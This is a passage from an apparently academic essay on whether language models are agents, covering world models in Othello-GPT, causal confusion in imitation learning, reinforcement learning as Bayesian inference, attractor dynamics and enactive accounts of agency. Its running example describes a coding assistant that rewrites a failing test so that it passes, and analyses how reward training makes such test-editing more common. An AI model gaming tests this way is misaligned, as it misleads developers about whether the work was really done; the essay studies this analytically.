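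Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, their detector scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a second network trained to pick out separate features in the activations raised this to about 75%. They have not yet shown that the shifts affect what the model does.

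Vafa and colleagues tested a model trained on championship games. Two different openings can lead to the same position, which should allow the same moves, but the model predicted a move after one opening that it rejected after the other. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. A predictor may therefore do well on familiar games without keeping a reliable record of the board. Training on random games probably makes such a record more necessary, since those games contain no strategy or standard openings to learn instead.

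A model that predicts one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a "myopic" Othello model, in which the calculations at one move were not adjusted to help predict later moves. It represented the board much less well than an ordinary model. It also trained less stably and predicted less accurately, so the difference may have other causes, but the result suggests that an ordinary predictor computes some things at each step for later use.

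Othello-GPT refutes the parrot argument's premise that training on form alone can produce only a record of which forms go together, but it doesn't refute the whole argument. The moves of an Othello game completely determine the position, whereas a text leaves most facts about the world undetermined. Bender and Koller could also say that the model has recovered the structure of the board without any idea that the structure concerns discs. In Davidson's terms, the model has at most something like the belief half of a reason. Li and colleagues didn't train it to win, and nothing they report suggests that it prefers one legal move to another because of where the move leads.

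### Seeing a choice and making one

A record of the current situation helps a system act only if the system can also work out what its own actions would change. Data about other people's actions can mislead a system about this, as *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A predictor learns from records of many rounds, which include the box opened and its contents but not what the expert knew. In these records, box 1 always contains the prize when it is opened.

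Now the predictor takes the expert's place. It can't tell where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of ½, and the random draw selects box 1. This choice becomes part of the sequence from which the predictor computes what comes next. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

because the expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't. The predictor is now certain of finding the prize, although the correct probability is still ½.

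The expert's choice is evidence because the position of the prize influenced it. The position had no influence on the predictor's random draw. Researchers write do(a = 1) for an action that somebody sets from outside, independently of its usual causes, and call it an intervention. If the predictor opens box 1 with some probability q wherever the prize is, then q cancels out:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

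The same mistake can make a system repeat a bad choice. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best starts by giving each a probability of 1/5. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best one, so the probability that it is should fall to 1/13. But an imitator that mistakes its own move for the expert's also counts the move as evidence, and the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the two factors double the odds that machine 3 is the best, so the imitator raises its probability from 1/5 to 1/3 even though it lost.

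Imitators that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds each. In another three runs, imitators that treated their own moves as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run. Six runs are weak evidence, but the calculation explains the pattern. Ortega and colleagues mention that the human brain seems to avoid a similar confusion by sending a copy of each muscle command to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

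*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could affect a language model. A user asks who wrote a certain research paper, and the model, lacking good information, happens to produce the name Maxwell. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then gives a high probability to further text that treats Maxwell as the author. Something similar could happen in the shop example. Developers who change an expected value have usually checked that the old one was wrong, so once the assistant has changed the 0 to a 5, the model may describe 5 as the correct charge, with no evidence except its own edit.

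This confusion would persist in a larger model trained on more data of the same kind, because it isn't caused by poor prediction of the records. It disappears if the text already contains what the expert knew. If the developer's instruction had included the rule that orders of exactly 50 euros ship free, the edit would carry no further information about the correct charge, even in the records.

### Learning from the results of its own actions

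Suppose the predictor opens boxes for 1,000 rounds and its developers train it on the records. About 500 of those rounds end with a frog, so the predictor learns that it finds the prize only half the time.

Ortega and colleagues propose a method that needs an expert available during training. The system acts, the world responds, and the expert then reveals what he would have done in the system's place. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the record continues from the action the system took. Recordings of experts are generally not enough, because they don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently in the same hidden circumstances.

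Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on its own attempts instead of an expert's. They tested this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. The correct setting was always the same for the first ten and changed from game to game for the last five. The model had first learned from experts who knew the full code, so it came to predict that the lock would open as soon as it had flipped the last switches. A measure of this error fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after retraining. The model found the right setting only slightly more often than before (17.1% of the time instead of 16.3%), as expected, since retraining couldn't reveal a code that changes every game.

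A predictor's outputs may also rest on wrong assumptions about its own later actions. In a game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Suppose a predictor has learned from players who choose at random. If its developers ask it for the first move of a winning game, it outputs hearts with a probability of 2/3, because most random players who start with diamonds choose hearts later and lose. But if the predictor started with diamonds, it would choose diamonds twice more and win, because every winning game that starts with diamonds continues that way.

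Retraining on its own winning games corrects this step by step. Before any retraining, the odds of diamonds to hearts on the first move are 1 to 2. Diamonds now always win and hearts win half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds:

1:2 → 1:1 → 2:1 → 4:1 → …

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best possible policy in any finite game of this general type, if the original model gives some probability to every move. Their experiments are small, and they leave extending the results to full-scale language models for future work.

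The forecaster comparison is weaker for an assistant trained with reinforcement learning than for a model straight from pretraining, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Its output then depends on what its actions bring about, as well as on what people have done in similar cases. But reinforcement learning corrects only the mistakes that affect the score. If a session passes because the model rewrote the test, training does not correct any error the model made about the charge.

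### What success would require

Some mathematical results concern what a system must have learned if it acts well, rather than what prediction can produce. As mentioned earlier, *Robust agents learn causal world models* shows that a system that keeps choosing well across enough changes to its environment must have learned what causes what there. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider a system that receives a description of each change and then makes a decision. Its choices need not be perfect, but the closer they are to the best ones, the more accurate the causal model that an observer can reconstruct from them.

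The proof assumes that the environment consists of a finite set of variables linked by causes, that the best decision differs from one version of the environment to another, and that the decision affects the outcome without altering the variables that the outcome depends on. The last assumption holds for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, since the umbrella doesn't change the weather, but not for a developer editing a program, since the edits change the program itself.

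*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose actions do change the environment, and considers a range of goals instead of a range of changes. Suppose a server answers 70% of requests, and an agent can choose whether to aim for at most k answers or more than k from its next 100 requests. If k is 50, a competent agent chooses "more than 50", and if k is 90, it chooses "at most 90". An observer can raise k until the choice flips, and infer that the agent's behaviour fits a success rate of about 70%. The error in this estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n steps, so going from 100 requests to 10,000 makes it ten times smaller.

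This theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also come reasonably close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to the given length. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

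Under their assumptions, these results together imply that any system that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks in changing conditions has learned more than surface correlations. Salvaggio concedes that agent systems are useful, but he can still call them parrots, because a system can be useful while performing far worse than the theorems require. The coding assistant that failed twice and then rewrote the test, for example, does not perform close to optimally on every goal.

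The theorems are also weaker than the titles may suggest. They show that an observer can extract a model of the environment from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a separate part that represents the environment. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous list, would meet their conditions if the list were good enough. An interpretationist can accept this, but someone like Fodor will want evidence of internal representations, such as Li and colleagues found in Othello-GPT.

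### Reward as a goal or as evidence

Reinforcement learning is usually described as teaching a system to pursue reward. A common version also produces exactly what a predictor would compute after updating on a particular piece of evidence.

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives to an output x, and r(x) the reward for x. Developers often want the new model p to earn high reward without moving too far from p₀, so that its text stays fluent and varied. They choose p to maximise

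average reward − β · KL(p‖p₀)

where KL(p‖p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily the difference counts. The best p is

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers. The original model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148, and the new probability of B is

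0.1 × 148 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 148) ≈ 0.94

The following table compares this with other probabilities that the developers might have given to B.

| Probability of B | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

A statistician can reach the same probability without using reward. She starts by giving B a probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then receives a message that is 148 times as likely if the answer is B as if it is A, so the odds become 148 to 9, which is again a probability of 0.94. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove that the two calculations always agree. The original model corresponds to the statistician's initial opinion, and exp(r(x)/β) corresponds to the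 evidence. They prefer this reading, and one advantage is that it explains the penalty, because a Bayesian update always starts from a prior opinion. To someone who thinks only of reward, the penalty looks like an extra that developers add to keep the text readable.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for an agent system's whole sequence of steps. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, 10% of the coding assistant's sessions repair the program, 2% edit the test and 88% fail. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise, and β is again 0.2. If the test results don't depend on chance, the formula gives 79% repairs, 16% edited tests and 5% failures. Cheating by editing the test becomes eight times as common, although it gets the same reward as a repair. The ratio of repairs to edited tests stays at 5 to 1 because the formula multiplies both by the same factor.

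In this example, the reward explains why most sessions now end with a passing test. The original model explains the 5 to 1 ratio between the two methods, since the reward is the same for both. Someone who knew only that the assistant pursues passing tests could not have predicted that ratio, and someone who knew only the original model would have expected 88% of the sessions to fail.

KL(p‖p₀) measures how much the reward adds, which depends on β. It is the average increase in log loss, in nats, from predicting the new model's output with the original model's probabilities instead of the new model's own. In the example with answers A and B, it is about 1.96 nats. If β were 1 instead of 0.2, the probability of B would rise only from 0.10 to 0.23 and the increase in log loss would be 0.07 nats, so mentioning a goal would hardly improve an observer's predictions. By the standard of Orseau and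 colleagues, describing a model in terms of reward therefore becomes more worthwhile as training moves it further from its original predictions.

In the example with the boxes, the predictor mistakenly took its own choice as evidence about where the prize was. The inference reading doesn't bring back that mistake, because the reward for each output comes from trying that output. If the developers rewarded the predictor for finding the prize, choosing either box would earn an average reward of ½, and the formula would leave the probabilities of both boxes unchanged.

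Both readings describe the best solution, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence holds only as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

Describing the finished model as a reward maximiser or a Bayesian reasoner doesn't show how it works, or whether it represents reward or evidence at all. A set of separate habits could produce the same probabilities as a search for outputs that will score well. The formula doesn't settle which of these the model would follow on an unfamiliar request, because it covers only outputs to which the developers' scoring procedure assigns a reward.

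## What does it add to call a language model a dynamical system?

The reward formula gives the probability of a finished session. A dynamical description shows how the session develops step by step and where it tends to go. Some philosophers have hoped to explain minds this way without mentioning computation or beliefs, and some scientists have used dynamical descriptions to identify which systems are agents. Experimenters have recently applied them to language models.

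### States, rules and attractors

In the simplest dynamical systems, the state is a single number. Take the rule

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 1

From 10, the state goes to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, and from −6 it goes to −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and so on. The distance to 2 halves at every step, so the state approaches 2 wherever it starts. The number 2 is an attractor, meaning a state or cycle that a system moves towards from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin. Under the rule xₜ₊₁ = xₜ², for example, 0 is an attractor, but its basin contains only the numbers between −1 and 1. From 2, the state goes to 4, 16, 256 and keeps growing without limit.

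A system that reaches the same end from many starting points isn't necessarily pursuing a goal, though it can look that way. The rule 0.5xₜ + 1 is the same as xₜ + 0.5(2 − xₜ), which is the formula for the target-seeking torpedo with a target of 2 and half of the error corrected at each step. A cup of tea follows a rule of the same form, with room temperature as the target, if the gap between its temperature and the room's halves every 20 minutes. If somebody heats the room, the target moves and the tea ends up warmer. But if somebody pours the tea into a vacuum flask, it cools more slowly and doesn't find another way to reach room temperature. The tea has no goal, so if the torpedo has one, the difference must lie in something that the equation leaves out.

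### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that minds may work more like a steam-engine governor than like a computer. James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, keeps an engine at a steady speed when its load changes. As Eliasmith (1997) explains in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, the engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a weight. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the throttle, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the throttle opens.

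The arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r · dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and the left-hand side is its acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward push from the spinning, where ω is the engine's speed and n is the number the gearing multiplies it by. The second term is the pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The third is friction at the hinges, which has strength r and opposes movement. A second equation describes how the engine's speed responds to the load and the throttle, and the throttle depends on θ. The speed and the angle therefore influence each other all the time.

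If the speed stays constant, the arms come to rest where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 20 centimetres long settle at about 40° when the spindle turns 76 times a minute, and at about 61° when it turns 95 times a minute.

An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the throttle and repeats. Such a device uses symbols that stand for the speed and follows its steps in a fixed order. According to van Gelder, Watt's governor does neither. He denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, because each continually affects the other and the two match neatly only after both have settled. He concluded that a system can do a task that seems to require computation and representation without using either, and that people may be such systems.

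William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the speed. The throttle has to respond to the speed but is connected to it only through the arms, so the angle stands in for the speed. If the arms jammed at 40° while the engine raced, the throttle would stay at the setting for normal speed, much as a person acts wrongly on a false belief. But this notion of representation is so undemanding that the metal strip in an old thermostat would also satisfy it. Bechtel's reply shows that van Gelder needed a stricter definition, but it doesn't show that the governor has anything like a belief.

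Eliasmith accepts that the governor has no representations but questions what this implies about minds. The governor is a single physical device. Unlike a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, it does not define an exact class of systems, so there is no way to decide whether a brain is relevantly similar to it. Van Gelder also allowed that dynamical models of the mind might contain representations, perhaps as attractors. Eliasmith answers that if representations can take so many forms, it is unclear why the governor has none.

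Eliasmith also objects that van Gelder classed artificial neural networks as dynamical rather than computational, although the researchers who study these networks describe them as computing. This objection applies directly to language models, which are neural networks. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, similarly thinks that the case against computation relies too heavily on intuitions about simple devices like the governor. He recommends a comparison with analog computers such as the MONIAC, which computes with flowing water even though the water levels change continuously according to physical laws.

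A language model is a neural network, so calling it a dynamical system doesn't imply that it lacks computation or representation. Othello-GPT, for example, computes its predictions from an internal record of the board, and one can also describe how that record changes from move to move.

### Three kinds of change in a language model

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) distinguishes three processes in a language model, each with a state and a rule, and points out where the comparison with physical systems is weak.

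| What changes | Rule | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, layer by layer | hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ) | There are only between 6 and about 100 steps, and each has its own rule |
| Weights, during training | wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) | The data and the step size η change as training goes on |
| Text, token by token | sₙ₊₁ = sₙ followed by a sampled token | The text keeps growing, so it never returns to an earlier state |

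In the first rule, hₖ stands for the activations after k layers and fₖ for what the next layer adds to them. In the second, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The third rule is the sampling loop described earlier, where the weights are fixed and are part of the rule rather than the state.

The idea of an attractor fits least well across layers, because it concerns what happens when the same rule is applied many times. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) nevertheless proposes that layers draw related inputs towards a common attractor. Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of the worlds of Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and *The Lord of the Rings*. By layer 24, prompts about the same world had similar activations even though they shared almost no keywords. Chytas and Singh could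 roughly reproduce the change in activations from the first layer to layer 24 by applying one simple shrinking rule several times.

That is a hypothesis about the model, because the fit doesn't show that the model itself repeats anything. Any network that sorts prompts by topic would produce clusters like these. Chytas and Singh also used the clusters to block answers about particular authors without retraining the model, but the method works whether or not the clusters are attractors. The case is stronger for text generation, where the model runs repeatedly on its own output.

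### Loops and cycles in generated text

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Farid compares this to a ball in a valley that random shaking may eventually throw out. The depth of the valley is the gap Δ between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of its best competitor, and the temperature T is the strength of the shaking. If only these two tokens matter and Δ is large, the probability of leaving the loop at any step is about exp(−Δ/T). Over N tokens, the expected number of escapes is about N · exp(−Δ/T), which reaches 1 when

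T = Δ / ln N

With a gap of 5, the model needs a temperature of about 1.1 to escape within 100 tokens, but only about 0.54 to escape within 10,000.

Farid found this dependence on length in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are older and mostly small models. The gap also grew as a phrase repeated, making the loop harder to leave, and then levelled off. He used the theory to design three ways of breaking loops. All three removed exact repetition, but none gave more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. He attributes this to the repeated phrase, which stays in the text and keeps influencing the model however the temperature changes.

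In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase sentences, then to paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions rather than wander through the huge number of possible ones. In a sentence about the American Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The model received only the latest version each time, so it couldn't copy the wording from two rounds earlier.

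To measure the pattern, Wang and colleagues compared each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds before:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

The distance d is 0 for identical texts and approaches 1 as more characters have to change. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A single paraphrase normally differs from its source by 0.68, which would give a similarity of 0.32. Comparisons between all the rounds showed that even-numbered versions resembled one another and odd-numbered versions formed a separate group, so τ was not high simply because the text had stopped changing.

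The experimenters then tried to break the cycle. It persisted when they chose among four prompts at random or alternated between four different models. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense. When they changed 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, whereas swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When they also showed the model the previous version and required a new one that differed from both, the model settled into a cycle of three versions.

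Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth. Their procedure may have strengthened the effect. In the main experiment they generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable, and picking one at random instead reduced the cycling.

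Not every loop settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model in two loops of 50 rounds each, both starting from the same sentence about the power of music to connect people. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. In the other, the prompt was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny then measured how similar the sentences were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

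| Loop | Similarity to the previous round | Similarity to the original sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.82 to 0.95 | Settled near 0.75 | Stayed in one region of meaning |
| Negation | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | Mostly below 0.2 | No stable region found |

Tacheny also defines an oscillating loop, which keeps returning to a few separate regions, but neither prompt produced one. This doesn't conflict with the cycles that Wang and colleagues found, because two wordings can alternate while their meaning stays the same.

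The experiment used only one starting sentence and ran each prompt only once. The outcome also closely follows the instructions, which were to keep the meaning the same in one prompt and to change it in the other. Although Tacheny calls these loops "agentic", the model had no tools and received nothing except its own last sentence. The coding assistant also receives test results, which could push a session out of a loop or keep it there.

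### Sensitivity to small differences

Some systems with fixed rules are unpredictable in practice because tiny differences in their starting states grow quickly. If two states begin at a distance d₀ and the distance grows as

d(t) ≈ d₀ · exp(λt)

with a positive λ, each extra unit of time multiplies the difference by the same factor. With λ = 0.1 per token, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 92 tokens. Such growth is a mark of chaos, provided the system also stays within limits. Weather is the familiar example.

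In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They made tiny changes to the numbers that encode the prompt without changing its words. The model always took the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause differences between runs. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, the two texts were identical until one token differed, then quickly became very different.

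To find out what carried the disturbance forward, they limited the model to a window of recent tokens. With a window of one token, the runs never split. With a very small window, the runs split almost at once. With a medium window, the runs stayed together because the altered prompt left the window before it changed any token. With a large window, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs split later. The disturbance therefore travels through attention, the part of the model that lets earlier tokens affect later ones.

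This is good evidence of sensitivity in that model but weaker evidence of chaos. If two tokens have scores of 3.0001 and 3.0000, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. The distance between runs jumps at that point instead of growing smoothly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that these jumps prevented a robust estimate of λ.

In the shop example, two sessions at temperature 0 could therefore diverge because of a trivial difference in the instruction. If one assistant repaired the program and the other edited the test, the developer would have less reason to attribute either choice to a stable goal. If they took different routes but both ended with a passing test, the goal would still explain that outcome.

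### What the dynamical description predicts

A complete statistical description covers all these results in principle, but nobody could have found the two-round cycle by looking at the probabilities for a single paraphrase. The dynamical description focuses on what happens when a step is repeated, and it predicts which interventions will matter. If a text is deep inside a basin, small changes should fade, as the synonyms mostly did, while a large enough change should move the text out of the basin.

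The intentional description does worse here, because it would lead someone to predict, wrongly, that a model asked for variety would keep looking for new wordings. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a more elaborate prompt that asked for more grammatical variety, τ fell only from 0.80 to 0.67. A mechanical account might eventually explain the cycle by tracing how the model favours certain phrases, but the dynamical prediction doesn't depend on having one.

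A developer could apply the same method to the coding assistant by starting many sessions with differently worded instructions, disturbing each one halfway, and counting how many still end with an edited test. If nearly all of them did, the edited test would be something like an attractor, and rewording the instruction slightly would do little to fix the problem. Deleting the record of failed attempts might work better.

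Such a result would not show that the assistant wanted to edit the test. The paraphrases also returned to their cycle after a disturbance, and it would be strange to say that the model wanted to alternate between "safeguard" and "protection". The developer would still need the experiment with the locked test file for evidence of a goal.

### Systems that keep their predictions true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a condition that might separate agents from other dynamical systems. According to his free energy principle, a system that stays in existence behaves as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to keep that model's predictions true. Its free energy is

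F = KL(q‖p(causes | o)) − ln p(o)

where o is what the system senses, p(o) is the probability that its model gives to sensing this, and q is its current estimate of the hidden causes. The second part, −ln p(o), is called surprise and has the same form as the loss in pretraining. The first part measures how far the estimate is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

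A system can reduce free energy by improving its estimate (perception) or by acting so that it senses what its model predicts. Friston calls the combination active inference. Suppose a woman's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Feeling cold then has a surprise of 2.30 nats, and feeling warm has a surprise of 0.11. When she is cold, she can reduce her surprise by putting on a coat. Her prediction of warmth functions as a desire, as long as she doesn't learn to expect the cold instead.

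Friston connects this to attractors. An organism has to stay within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C, and it returns to that range when disturbed. It also needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Friston defines this boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose state, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about the inside by observing the outside. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the organism, and active states, through which the organism affects its surroundings.

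*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri, 2022) objects that this treats a boundary in a model as a boundary in the world. Markov blankets come from statistics, where a researcher uses them to work out which variables she can ignore. Suppose that clouds affect whether it rains, and that only rain makes a street wet. Once we know whether it rained, the clouds give no further information about whether the street is wet. Rain is then a Markov blanket between the clouds and the street, but it is not the surface of any object. If the researcher adds a lorry that washes the street on cloudless days, rain alone is no longer a blanket between the clouds and the street. The blanket depends on which variables she included, so finding one doesn't show where an agent begins and ends. Friston could choose the variables on physical grounds, but he would then be using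 those grounds, rather than the blanket, to identify the agent.

The proposal may also count too many systems as performing active inference. In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg rewrote the equations of Watt's governor as a process that reduces errors in predicting the engine. They suggest that the governor's "model" of the engine is only an observer's description. Friston and his colleagues have since tried to identify a narrower class of systems that also infer their own actions and would be better candidates for agency.

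Language models show why low surprise is not enough. Pretraining reduces surprise without any action on the world, and a model stuck in a loop during generation receives almost exactly the text it predicts. In the paraphrasing experiments, each new version became more predictable from the last until the effect levelled off. Judged by surprise alone, these would be among the model's greatest successes. Critics of Friston have raised the same problem about animals, which could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, empty room. He answers that an animal's model predicts food and movement, so the animal would soon be surprised by the room. A similar answer for a language model would have to identify predictions that the model keeps and acts to make true, such as a prediction that the tests will pass.

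Van Gelder answered the complaint that everything is a dynamical system by restricting the term to systems whose behaviour depends on distances between their states, as the governor's depends on how far its arms have swung. This excludes an ordinary Turing machine, whose symbols differ from one another but are not nearer or further apart. It still includes the governor, the solar system, the cup of tea and a language model's activations, so it gives no more reason to call the model an agent than to call the tea one. Agency requires a further condition, and one candidate is that the system must keep itself in existence by what it does. An animal has to do this because it dies if its body settles at room temperature, whereas tea at room temperature is still tea.

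## Must an agent have goals of its own making?

On the enactive account of agency, agents are systems that produce and maintain themselves, and their most basic goals follow from what they must do to survive. A bacterium, for example, must feed or it falls apart, whereas a language model stays unchanged on its disk when nobody runs it. On this account, a machine that only serves goals from outside is not an agent, however capable it is.

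### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that most definitions of an agent use words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them, so the definitions don't help anyone find out whether a system is acting in the first place. These definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. *Defining Agency* turns this idea into three conditions.

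On this account, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, a condition called individuality. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because somebody groups them together, and a gas fills a certain space only because a container holds it there, so neither meets the condition.

An agent must also be the source of its exchange with its surroundings. They call this interactional asymmetry. It isn't enough to ask who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistics may not help either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. The difference lies in how the descent began, and three equations express it:

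dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

Here S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the system changes one of those conditions, p, during a limited time T. For example, the ground supports a diver standing on a cliff. When she jumps, she removes that support, and gravity pulls her down. The person who falls also loses the support of the ground, but he did not make that change himself.

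The last condition, normativity, is that the system must adjust its exchange to meet a norm of its own, meaning a standard that it can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A clock can run slow, but only by the standards of people who want to know the time.

Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases by these conditions.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the exchange? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
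|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to only one exchange. The person with the tremor is an agent when she picks up a cup, and the kitten is an agent when it crawls back to its mother.

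### The bacterium

A bacterium's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. If either failed, the other would deteriorate. The bacterium therefore produces its own boundary, whether or not anyone observes it.

The same facts give the bacterium norms. Sugar is good for it because sugar keeps these processes going, and a poison that breaks up the membrane is bad for it. This is true whether or not a designer or observer prefers one to the other.

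The bacterium is also the source of its movement towards the sugar. It can detect whether the concentration is rising or falling as it swims, though it can't tell which way the sugar lies. It repeatedly swims fairly straight for a while, then tumbles into a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. If runs towards the sugar last two seconds on average and runs away from it last one, then after one run in each direction the bacterium is one second's swim closer to the sugar. In the equations, p is the rate of tumbling, which the bacterium changes to suit its needs.

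Unlike a cooling cup of tea, a bacterium dies if it reaches equilibrium with its surroundings. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) writes that goals take the place of equilibria in agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues then define an agent without mentioning life, as a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also change its exchange with its surroundings in ways that help to keep some of those processes going. Living things in need of food or shelter qualify, and so might other networks, such as a person's habits, which support one another and fade without practice. Barandiaran and Almendros use such networks of habits to explain goals that have little to do with staying alive. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get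 a sentence right because her identity depends on doing such things well.

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a part that regulates behaviour by a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts as an outside constraint even if it is inside the system. They therefore use the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. But the common bacterium *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, which suggests that its steering works partly by a fixed rule. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they have not settled how to treat reflexes, which can help an organism while working independently of the rest of it. If they exclude reflexes, many bacteria become doubtful agents, and if they include them, they need another reason to exclude a fixed rule in a machine.

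### The conditions applied to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails two of the conditions and partly fails the third.

A language model does not meet the individuality condition because people build it, store it and supply its power, and its output does nothing to keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the system would be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

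A model fails the normativity condition because it is never at risk. The loss that training reduces is an external standard, and a model in use is not harmed by answering badly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but never "realises" them unprompted.

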